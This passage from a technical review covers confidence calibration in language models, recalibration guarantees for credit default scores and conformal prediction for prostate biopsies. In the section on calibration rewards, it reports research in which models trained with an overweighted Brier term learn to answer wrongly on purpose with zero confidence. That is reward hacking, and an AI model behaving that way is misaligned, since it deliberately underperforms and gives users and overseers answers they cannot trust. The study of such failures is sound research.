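In all three cases, ECE fell on familiar tasks and rose on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because stated confidence was already very high, and training raised accuracy toward it on familiar tasks but barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones. After training on HotpotQA, the model was right on 63% of HotpotQA questions, with an ECE of 37%, and on 54% of unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 46%. Accuracy and ECE add up to 100% in both cases, so the model's stated confidence must have been close to 100% for almost every answer. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

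Training on human ratings can also make a language model overconfident. Reward models learn to imitate human ratings and then score a language model's answers. Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

How overconfident a model appears also depends on the test. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and preregistered their main analyses. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 59%. Nearly all of them were underconfident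 on school-level science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. To study it in models, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but not the type of question. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. Average confidence was 34% for a one-year margin, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for a 20-year margin, where it was 92%. Confidence therefore rose much less than the actual probability as the margin widened.

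Michael and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence equals its accuracy on a test where it gets 75% right, but changes by only 6 points for every 10-point change in accuracy. Its confidence will be 63% on a hard test with 55% accuracy and 87% on an easy test with 95% accuracy. The model is overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, even though it has no general tendency toward overconfidence. An average gap of 9 points therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

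Some models adjusted to difficulty much better than others. The five reasoning models, post-trained to work through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval, compared with 0.15 for the six ordinary chat models. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% while its actual chance of success was 53%, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

The study's data cleaning may have slightly affected the results. The study kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. It also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which were arguably the best calibrated.

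### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a leaderboard for 2,500 very difficult questions written by subject experts, and models state a confidence with each answer. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. At launch in early 2025, the models were severely overconfident, typically with accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

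By November 2026 the scores were much better. The table shows the top of the leaderboard but omits the fourth-placed model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which answered 46.1% of questions correctly and has no calibration figure. The last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
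|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 51% | 55% |
| 6 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |

More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. The models in second and third place are almost equally accurate, but one has a calibration error of 20%, while the other's is only slightly lower than it would be with 100% confidence in every answer. The model in 20th place has an accuracy of only 20%, but its calibration error (34%) is lower than the leader's.

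These numbers exaggerate how overconfident the models are in general, because the organizers selected questions that models got wrong. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives 100,000 answers with 95% confidence, of which 95,000 are right. On an exam containing only the 5,000 questions it got wrong, it would score 0% with an average confidence of 95%.

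This effect was strongest for the models used in the filtering. Later models were not used in it, so the current figures are fairer than those from the launch, although these models probably share some of the same weaknesses. The exam is also still hard by design, and the hard-easy effect alone would produce overconfidence on it.

### Adding calibration to the reward

If a reward for correctness alone encourages overconfidence, one can change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q after its answer and use the reward

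z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The second term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. This means that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one.

One might worry that the model could get a better calibration score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong. To see why this doesn't pay, let p be the probability that an answer is right. The expected reward works out as

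p² − (q − p)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, choosing an answer less likely to be right would lower the maximum expected reward.

The balance between the two terms matters because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward for trying to answer correctly is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. On such hard questions, a model earns a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some source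 paragraphs missing, and got the following accuracies.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score alone, negated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

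In the original experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR had a much lower ECE than ordinary RLVR and almost the same accuracy. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.03 compared with 0.37 for RLVR, and its accuracy was 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On maths, its ECE was 0.10 compared with 0.26, again with almost the same accuracy. The AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model's confidence also became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

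A separate model trained to predict the RLVR model's mistakes did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On maths it had the same ECE as RLCR and a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's clearer advantages were that it needs only one model and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that training a language model to be better calibrated reduces its accuracy when a single reward covers both. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, the adjustment that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. In their tests on the 2024 AIME, a model trained with RLCR, which rewards both accuracy and calibration, got 32.8% right, while one trained with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness, got 40.0%.

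The paper's own method, DCPO, rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. Solution tokens get the usual reward for correctness. Confidence tokens get a reward based on how close the stated confidence is to a target, which combines the correctness of that reply with the share of correct replies in a group of attempts at the same question. DCPO scored 41.6% on the AIME. Across five benchmarks, it averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR.

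RLCR may not have to lose accuracy. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a seven-point difference is about two problems. Across all five benchmarks, the RLVR model got 60.4% right when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as RLCR requires. The loss that can be attributed to the RLCR reward is then about one point.

Wang and colleagues later trained the same model, Qwen3 8B, with each of the three methods and tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight others. On maths, accuracy was 64.2% with RLVR, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. On the other benchmarks, it was about 44% with all three. These results and those of Tan and colleagues make it unlikely that RLCR generally reduces accuracy. The proof of a conflict may still hold for individual training steps, and the conflict may affect some training set-ups more than others.

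Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward, which is based on the absolute distance from the target, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets 70% of its attempts at a question right and can't tell which ones. With an even mix, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.85 minimizes the expected distance, but it is 15 points above the model's actual accuracy. Still, DCPO was about as well calibrated as RLCR in both studies that compared them, so the flaw may matter little at the settings they used.

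In practice, models also rarely state low confidences. When Wang and colleagues sampled from three models before this kind of training, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so the model has little chance to learn when a low value would be right. Qwen3 8B showed the hard-easy effect after RLCR, with accuracy 39 points lower on one maths benchmark than on an easier one but average confidence only 10 points lower.

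Supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on examples spread evenly across the full range of confidences, lowered its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly.

### Better calibration without a guarantee

The proof behind RLCR describes the best possible response to the reward, but training only approximates it, and how closely depends on the questions. The model with an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA averaged 0.21 on six unfamiliar benchmarks, where it also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The 0.03 is also an average, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be much larger for some answers.

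In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to train models to give several answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with its own confidence. The lists resemble prediction sets, but the researchers note that they aren't guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

Calibration training can make a later guarantee less restrictive if it improves the ranking of answers, but developers still have to count errors on held-out questions. They have to repeat the count after any further training, because the old count was made on a model with different weights.

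## Credit default scores: which recalibrated probabilities can be guaranteed

A bank needs accurate probabilities of default, not just a ranking of applicants by risk. Suppose its model gives an applicant for a $10,000 loan a 5% chance of defaulting, and the bank would recover nothing after a default. The expected loss is $500, which the interest has to cover. If the real chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1,000 and the loan may be unprofitable. The bank can correct its model's probabilities with temperature scaling or a similar method, but it also needs to know how wrong the corrected probabilities could still be.

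Here the model reports the probability that an applicant will default, rather than the probability that an answer is correct, but the mathematics is the same. Let X be the information about an applicant, let Y be 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise, and let h(X) be the reported probability. Calibration means that h(X) = E[Y | h(X)], where the right-hand side is the share of defaults among applicants with the same reported probability.

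### Errors that cancel within a bin

The usual check is to sort test cases into bins by reported probability and compute the ECE. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found that this check can miss much of the error. They took an image classifier that labelled 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and recalibrated it on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to turn scores into probabilities. They then measured the remaining error on 25,000 other images. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02. With finer bins it was at least twice as high. (Their main measure is the root of the average squared gap, but they found the same pattern with ECE.)

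A coarse bin can hide errors of opposite sign. Suppose a model gives 500 applicants a 12% probability of default and another 500 a probability of 18%, but the first group defaults at a rate of 18% and the second at 12%. In a bin that contains both groups, the average prediction and the default rate are both 15%, so the model appears calibrated.

| Reported probability | Applicants | Defaults | Gap |
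|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 500 | 90 (18%) | 0.06 |
| 18% | 500 | 60 (12%) | 0.06 |
| Both in one bin (average 15%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 0 |

The ECE is zero with one bin from 10 to 20%, and 0.06 with a bin for each group. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can understate the error but never overstate it, because the absolute value of the average gap in a bin is at most the average absolute gap. For any choice of bins and any model with a continuous, one-to-one output, they construct a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

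That proof assumes unlimited test data. In a finite sample, chance has the opposite effect and raises the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives probabilities close to 20% and is tested on 10,000 cases in 100 bins. Each bin has 100 cases, so the observed default rate typically misses 20% by 3 or 4 percentage points, and the ECE comes out at about 0.03 instead of zero. With ten bins it would be about 0.01. A published ECE may therefore be too low because coarse bins hide real errors, or too high because fine bins add spurious ones. If the ECE rises with finer bins, the increase could reflect real errors or chance, although Kumar and colleagues report that the increase on ImageNet was statistically significant. They recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected noise from each bin.

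Even without noise, finer bins would not establish that a model that can output any value between 0 and 1 is calibrated, because the true default rate could still rise and fall within each bin, however narrow.

### Why smooth corrections come without a guarantee

This problem affects the correction as well as the check. A recalibration method takes a model and n calibration cases and returns a corrected model hₙ. Ideally, it would satisfy

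P(|E[Y | hₙ(X)] − hₙ(X)| ≤ εₙ) ≥ 1 − α

for every original model and every data distribution, with α fixed somewhere below one half and the margin εₙ shrinking to zero as n grows. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is impossible for any method that always gives different outputs to different scores. Platt scaling and temperature scaling both work this way, since they stretch or bend the scale of scores without merging any values. More calibration data doesn't help.

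The proof uses confidence intervals and prediction sets. If hₙ(X) is within ε of the true frequency in at least 1 − α of cases, then the interval from hₙ(X) − ε to hₙ(X) + ε contains the true frequency in those cases, so it is a confidence interval.

Suppose the scores are so finely graded that no two applicants share one. A list of a billion applicants drawn from the population, with their outcomes recorded, can be treated as a population of its own. Each score occurs only once on the list, so the default rate at that score is one person's outcome, 0 or 1. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including this one, so the interval must contain that person's outcome at least 1 − α of the time.

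With 1,000 calibration cases, sampling from the list is almost impossible to tell from sampling from the original population. The only difference is that the same person could be drawn from the list twice, which has a chance of about one in 2,000. The interval must therefore contain the outcome nearly as often in the original population as in the list, and the difference shrinks to zero as the list grows. So an interval meant to contain a frequency must also contain the outcome itself, which makes it a prediction set.

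Finally, suppose that every applicant in the original population has a 50% chance of defaulting. The interval contains the frequency, 0.5, at least 1 − α of the time and the outcome at least 1 − α of the time, so it contains both at least 1 − 2α of the time. Since the outcome is 0 or 1, an interval containing both must be at least 0.5 long, so ε is at least 0.25. With ε at 0.25, the guarantee would only place a reported 50% between 25% and 75%, which is too wide to be of use to a bank.

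The theorem covers one-to-one corrections, and Gupta and colleagues only conjectured that it extends to every parametric method with continuous output. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result for finite samples. If a procedure guarantees a low ECE for every distribution, and outcomes are not nearly certain in advance, then the model it returns must usually give most cases one of at most n² distinct values. This limit rules out a continuous output, though it allows a million values when n = 1,000.

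Temperature scaling may still work well in practice, but any guarantee for it has to rest on an assumption about the data. A bank could assume, for example, that default rates change smoothly with the score, so that applicants scored at 12.0% and 12.1% are about equally risky. That seems reasonable for credit, but Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such an assumption from the data.

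Platt scaling can also fail because its S-shaped curve may not fit the data. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with only four distinct scores in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with infinite data.

### Histogram binning

If a model outputs only a few distinct values, many applicants share each one, and the bank can count how many of them default. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed a method in 2001 that makes any model behave this way. It is called histogram binning, and it works as follows:

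1. Use the existing model to score every calibration case.
2. Sort the cases by score and cut them into B bins of equal size.
3. Calculate the share of defaults in each bin.
4. For a new applicant, find the bin that contains their score and report its share of defaults.

The original model only assigns borrowers to bins, and its probabilities are then discarded. If the model is poor, the bins will have similar default rates, but those rates will still be about right.

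If the bank fixes the bin boundaries in advance, the m calibration cases in a bin are independent draws from the applicants in that score range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each bin separately. To cover all B bins at once, we allow each of them a failure probability of α/B, so that the total is at most α. Setting the inequality's bound, 2·exp(−2mt²), equal to α/B and solving for t gives

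t = √(ln(2B/α) / 2m).

Suppose there are ten bins of 500 people each, α is 10%, and 90 people in one bin defaulted. The bank reports 18% for anyone in that bin. The margin is √(ln 200 / 1,000), or 7.3 percentage points, so the true rate is between 10.7% and 25.3%. If the bank cared only about this bin and had chosen it beforehand, the margin would be 5.5 points.

This margin is wider than necessary for safe borrowers, because it allows for the worst case, a default rate near 50%. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that depends on the observed variance. If only 5 of the 500 people in a bin defaulted, this bound gives a margin of 4.9 points instead of 7.3. But for the bin with 90 defaults, it gives 9.2 points, which is wider than Hoeffding's margin.

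Both bounds also hold only if the bank fixes the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks precise enough, it may stop when the result happens to be misleading. Gupta and colleagues have a version that holds at every sample size simultaneously, and they describe the loss of precision as small. The margin does shrink at nearly the same rate as cases are added, but the constants are large. For the bin with 90 defaults in 500, the margin rises from 9 to about 22 points.

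### Thirty thousand credit card customers

Because the boundaries of equal-sized bins depend on the calibration data, the safe solution is to split the data, using one part to set the boundaries and the other to count defaults. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, worked out how much data this requires. With ten bins, guaranteeing that 90% of predictions are within 10 percentage points of the true rate takes about 17,500 calibration cases, including 8,000 to set the boundaries. This estimate optimistically assumes that a constant in the proof, originally at least 2,000, could be reduced to 100. With the original constant, setting the boundaries would take more than 160,000 cases.

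Gupta and Ramdas then tested the method on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. They trained a logistic regression model on 10,000 records, used another 5,000 for Platt scaling, and drew calibration and test sets from the remaining 15,000. They repeated the draw 100 times, with 5,000 test cases each time. Histogram binning with a split reached the target with 1,000 calibration cases rather than 17,500.

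They showed the results in what they call a validity plot. For each margin ε on the horizontal axis, the plot gives the share of predictions within ε of the default rate in the test data. The average height of the curve is one minus the ECE, so the plot shows both the ECE and how the errors are distributed. In one illustration, the ten bins had errors of 0.0015, 0.002, 0.008, 0.016, 0.017, 0.019, 0.022, 0.029, 0.039 and 0.071. The ECE is only about 0.023, but probabilities in the worst bin are off by about 7 percentage points. Unlike a reliability diagram, a validity plot doesn't show which probabilities are wrong or in which direction.

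Splitting the data was unnecessary and made the predictions less accurate. With 1,000 calibration cases, 63% of predictions were within 5 percentage points of the test rate when the researchers split the data, compared with 79% when they used all the cases for both purposes.

The same calibration cases can be used to set the bin boundaries and estimate the default rates if the cases that mark the boundaries are left out of the estimates, although using data twice often invalidates a guarantee. Suppose there are 1,001 calibration cases and two bins, with the median score as the boundary. Once we know the median, the 500 cases below it behave exactly like 500 fresh draws from applicants with scores below that value, so their outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the default rate in that range. With ten bins, this method leaves out nine boundary cases instead of setting aside half the data to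 choose the boundaries.

The resulting bound is almost the same as for fixed bins. With probability at least 1 − α, every bin's reported rate is within

ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

of the true rate, where ⌊n/B⌋ is the number of cases per bin, rounded down. If it is enough for the margin to hold for a share 1 − α of predictions on average, ln(2/α) replaces ln(2B/α), given a tiny random adjustment that keeps any two bins from having exactly the same rate. The margins for ten bins and α = 10% are as follows.

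| Calibration cases | Margin for 90% of predictions | Margin for every bin at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.3 points | 16.4 points |
| 5,000 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 20,000 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |

The target that seemed to need 17,500 cases now takes about 1,500, or 2,900 for every bin at once.

In the right-hand column, 90% of calibration samples produce rates that are all within the margin, and the other 10% may produce at least one outside it. The middle column averages over both calibration samples and applicants, so a bank can't use it to tell how likely its own rates are to all be within the margin.

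With 1,000 cases, the guaranteed performance is well below the measured performance. The measured share of predictions within 5 points is 79%, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a margin that small at that sample size. With 3,000 or 7,000 cases, guaranteed and measured performance nearly match. At 7,000, the measured curve falls slightly below the guaranteed one, which Gupta and Ramdas attribute to noise in the test set.

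They also compared histogram binning with other methods on the same data. Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, did well for most predictions but badly in the worst bin, because some bins contained very few people. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, had the same weakness.

### What the guarantee costs

With B bins, the bank gets only B different probabilities. With a single bin, about 150 cases are enough to guarantee a 10-point margin, but every applicant gets the same probability. More bins distinguish applicants better, but each bin has fewer cases and a wider margin. For α = 10%, Gupta and Ramdas suggest about 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

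This loses more information when risk varies more within a bin. If the true default probabilities in a bin are spread evenly over a range of width w, replacing them all with their average adds w²/12 to the Brier score for that bin. The increase is less than 0.001 for a bin from 10 to 20%, but the riskiest tenth of borrowers might range from 40 to 90%, which would make it about 0.02. Bins with equal numbers of people are therefore likely to be least precise for the applicants on whom a lender could lose the most money.

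The margins are also wide compared with the default rates of low-risk customers. Suppose 25 of the 500 people in a bin defaulted, a rate of 5%. With a margin of 5.5 points, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10.5%, and the expected loss on a $10,000 loan could be as high as $1,050. The exact binomial calculation gives a much narrower range for this one bin, roughly 3.5 to 7% at 90% confidence. A bank with many low-risk customers should probably use that calculation.

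Kumar and colleagues propose a compromise called scaling-binning for when calibration data are scarce. It fits a smooth curve such as Platt's, sorts the cases into bins, and reports the curve's average value in each bin instead of the observed share of defaults. In a small bin, the curve's average is less noisy than the share of defaults because the curve's values are close together, while the outcomes are all 0 or 1. To reach an error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε², and scaling-binning needs one roughly proportional to B + 1/ε². With 100 bins and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 40,000 and 500, but each must be multiplied by a constant that may be large and differs between the methods.

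In the credit experiment, scaling-binning was nearly the best method with 1,000 calibration cases, but histogram binning was better with 7,000. Scaling-binning also has a weaker guarantee, which is that its result will be almost as well calibrated as the best curve of the chosen type, up to a factor of about 1.4. Gupta and Ramdas point out that for some data distributions even the best curve is badly calibrated.

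All these guarantees apply to groups of applicants rather than to individuals. A reported 18% means that about 18% of applicants in that score range default. The range could include a salaried employee with a 3% risk and a failing business owner with a 50% risk, if the model can't tell them apart. The 18% would be correct for the bank's portfolio even though it is wrong for both of them. More calibration data would make the 18% more precise, but the bank would need a better model to separate the two applicants.

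### Venn prediction

Venn prediction is a relative of conformal prediction that outputs probabilities instead of prediction sets. It sorts cases into categories, as histogram binning does, but it also counts the new case. Since the new outcome is unknown, it calculates the category's default rate twice, once for each possible outcome. Suppose an applicant's category contains 99 calibration cases, 18 of them defaults. If the applicant repays, the category will have 18 defaults in 100, and if the applicant defaults, it will have 19. The prediction is a pair of default probabilities, 18% and 19%.

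One of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. If the applicant defaults, the category has 19 defaults among 100 people. Under exchangeability, the new applicant is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability of default was 19%. But we can't tell which of the two probabilities to use without knowing the outcome.

Choosing good categories can be hard. A popular version, Venn-Abers prediction, avoids this by running isotonic regression twice, once with the new case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to merge the resulting probabilities, p₀ and p₁, into p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). If p₀ is 18% and p₁ is 19%, the merged probability is 18.8%.

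Löfström and colleagues write that the interval between the two probabilities must contain the true one. This is misleading if "true" means the long-run default rate of people in the category. If that rate is 25%, a sample of 99 will still have 18 or fewer defaults about 7% of the time, and the interval will then be too low. Gupta and colleagues explain that the interval can miss the rate because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the uncertainty about a rate estimated from n cases shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 12 percentage points on either side, while the Venn interval is one percentage point wide. They tried to turn the interval into an ordinary calibration guarantee but could prove one only in cases such as histogram binning.

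### Newer ways to test calibration

A bank may prefer to keep a continuous score and test whether it is calibrated well enough. Recent work has improved such tests, but the impossibility theorem still applies.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the calibration error without bins. It fits a flexible correction on part of the test data and uses it on the rest only to decide whether each reported probability is too low or too high. In the example with two groups of applicants, a good correction would mark the 12% as too low and the 18% as too high. The estimate is the average amount by which outcomes differ from the reported probabilities in the predicted direction, which is 0.06 in this example. If the correction got the direction wrong for one group, that group would contribute −0.06 and the estimate would fall to zero.

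Mistakes in the correction can therefore only lower the estimate, apart from sampling noise, so on average it never exceeds the true error. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. The method can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, and it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-label tasks in tests where the true error was known. A clearly positive result is good evidence of miscalibration, but a result near zero is weaker evidence of calibration because the fitted correction may have missed a pattern.

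Rossellini and colleagues instead change the measure of calibration error, because they want one that can be estimated from a finite sample and also protects people who act on the probabilities. ECE can't be estimated this way for continuous scores. Distance from calibration, which measures how far a model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one, can be small even when the probabilities lead to bad decisions. Suppose 75% of a group will default, and a model gives 74% to everyone who will default and 76% to everyone who will repay. The model is within one point of a calibrated one, which would give everybody 75%. But a bank that rejects applicants at 75% or above would get every decision wrong.

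Their own measure, the cutoff calibration error, is

sup over intervals I of |E[(Y − h(X)) · 1{h(X) ∈ I}]|,

where 1{h(X) ∈ I} is 1 if the reported probability lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the largest total error in any range of probabilities, with each gap weighted by the share of cases it affects. For the applicants at 12 and 18%, the worst interval contains just one of the two groups, and the error is 0.06 × ½ = 0.03. If the bank approves everyone below some cutoff, a small value ensures that no correction that preserves the order of applicants would improve its decisions by much.

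The cutoff error can be estimated for any model, including one with continuous output. With n cases, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant 20 makes this impractical for now. With 10,000 cases and δ = 10%, the margin is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 200,000 cases. Histogram binning with ten bins and 10,000 cases keeps the ECE below 0.052 at the same confidence level. The cutoff error is never larger than the ECE, so it is also below 0.052.

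## Prostate biopsies: prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

To check for prostate cancer, a doctor removes several thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. An image model can classify scans of the same tissue, but missing a cancer is much worse than asking a pathologist to look, so the model needs a reliable way to abstain. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built for a Swedish screening trial. Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to build a prediction set, rather than correcting them as histogram binning does. Here the set can be "benign", "cancer" or both, and a pathologist reviews the cases that get both.

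The biopsies came from men aged 50 to 69 who took part in the trial in Stockholm between 2012 and 2015. The model used 30 neural networks to classify small patches of each slide as benign or malignant and another 30 to grade the malignant ones. A separate classifier turned their outputs into a diagnosis for the whole biopsy. The training set had 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men, the calibration set had 837 from 123 other men, and the main test set had 794 from a further 123.

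### How to build a prediction set

The study used split conformal prediction, also known as inductive conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. It starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how poorly a label fits a case. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the label. If the model gives a biopsy a 95% probability of cancer, the score is 0.05 for "cancer" and 0.95 for "benign". The method then works as follows:

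1. Train the model and fix the score function.
2. Score each of the n calibration cases with its true label.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, score every possible label and include each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration biopsies and α is 0.1, so k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%.

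| Model's probability of cancer | Score for "cancer" | Score for "benign" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | cancer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | cancer, benign |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | benign |

With a more accurate model, the 90th smallest score might be only 0.40. A label would then need a probability of at least 60% to be included, so a biopsy with a 55% probability of cancer would get an empty set. An empty set never contains the true label, so it counts against coverage.

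The original method, full conformal prediction, doesn't set any data aside. It adds the new case to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the model every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this uses the data more efficiently but takes far more computation. It would be impractical here because 60 neural networks would need retraining for every biopsy.

### Why the coverage holds

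The proof uses the rank argument for exchangeable scores. Let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ the score of the new biopsy's true label. We don't need to know that label, because step 4 tests every label, including the true one. The set therefore contains the true label exactly when S₁₀₀ is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score.

If there are no ties, this happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below S₁₀₀, which means that S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. The score function was fixed before calibration, so if the 100 biopsies are exchangeable, their scores are too. S₁₀₀ is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and

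P(the set contains the true label) = 90/100.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties can only make it higher.

The proof also gives a minimum size for the calibration set. With 50 cases and α = 0.01, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label. The method can exclude labels only if the calibration set has at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

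The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but the sets can become useless. Suppose a model always gives one label 95% and the other 5%. If it is right 95% of the time, about 94 of the 99 calibration scores will be 0.05 and the other five 0.95. The 90th smallest is 0.05, so each set contains only the 95% label. If the model is overconfident and is right only 84% of the time, about 83 scores will be 0.05 and 16 will be 0.95. The 90th smallest is then 0.95, so every set contains both labels.

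### Coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A hospital would calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of biopsies, so it needs to know how far its own coverage could be from 90%. If the cases are independent draws and there are no ties, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This is the distribution of the k-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. It applies because replacing each score with the share of the population that has a lower score makes the scores uniform without changing their order.

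With 99 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or 3.0 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. The standard deviation falls to 0.9 points with 1,000 cases and 0.3 points with 10,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which usually gives coverage between 88 and 92%.

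*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that measured coverage varies even more, because the test set is also a sample. With 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, sampling variation in the two sets gives measured coverage a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A single test that finds 86% coverage is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

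Recent work replaces the guarantee on average coverage with one for a single calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, guarantee a minimum coverage at a chosen level of confidence. Their method is meant for engineering models, such as those that predict stress on an aircraft, where some parts of the surface have very little data. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the Beta distribution to find the least cautious threshold that achieves this. To get at least 90% coverage for nine in ten calibration sets of 99 cases, we have to use the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 94% and makes the prediction sets larger.

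### Separate thresholds for cancer and benign tissue

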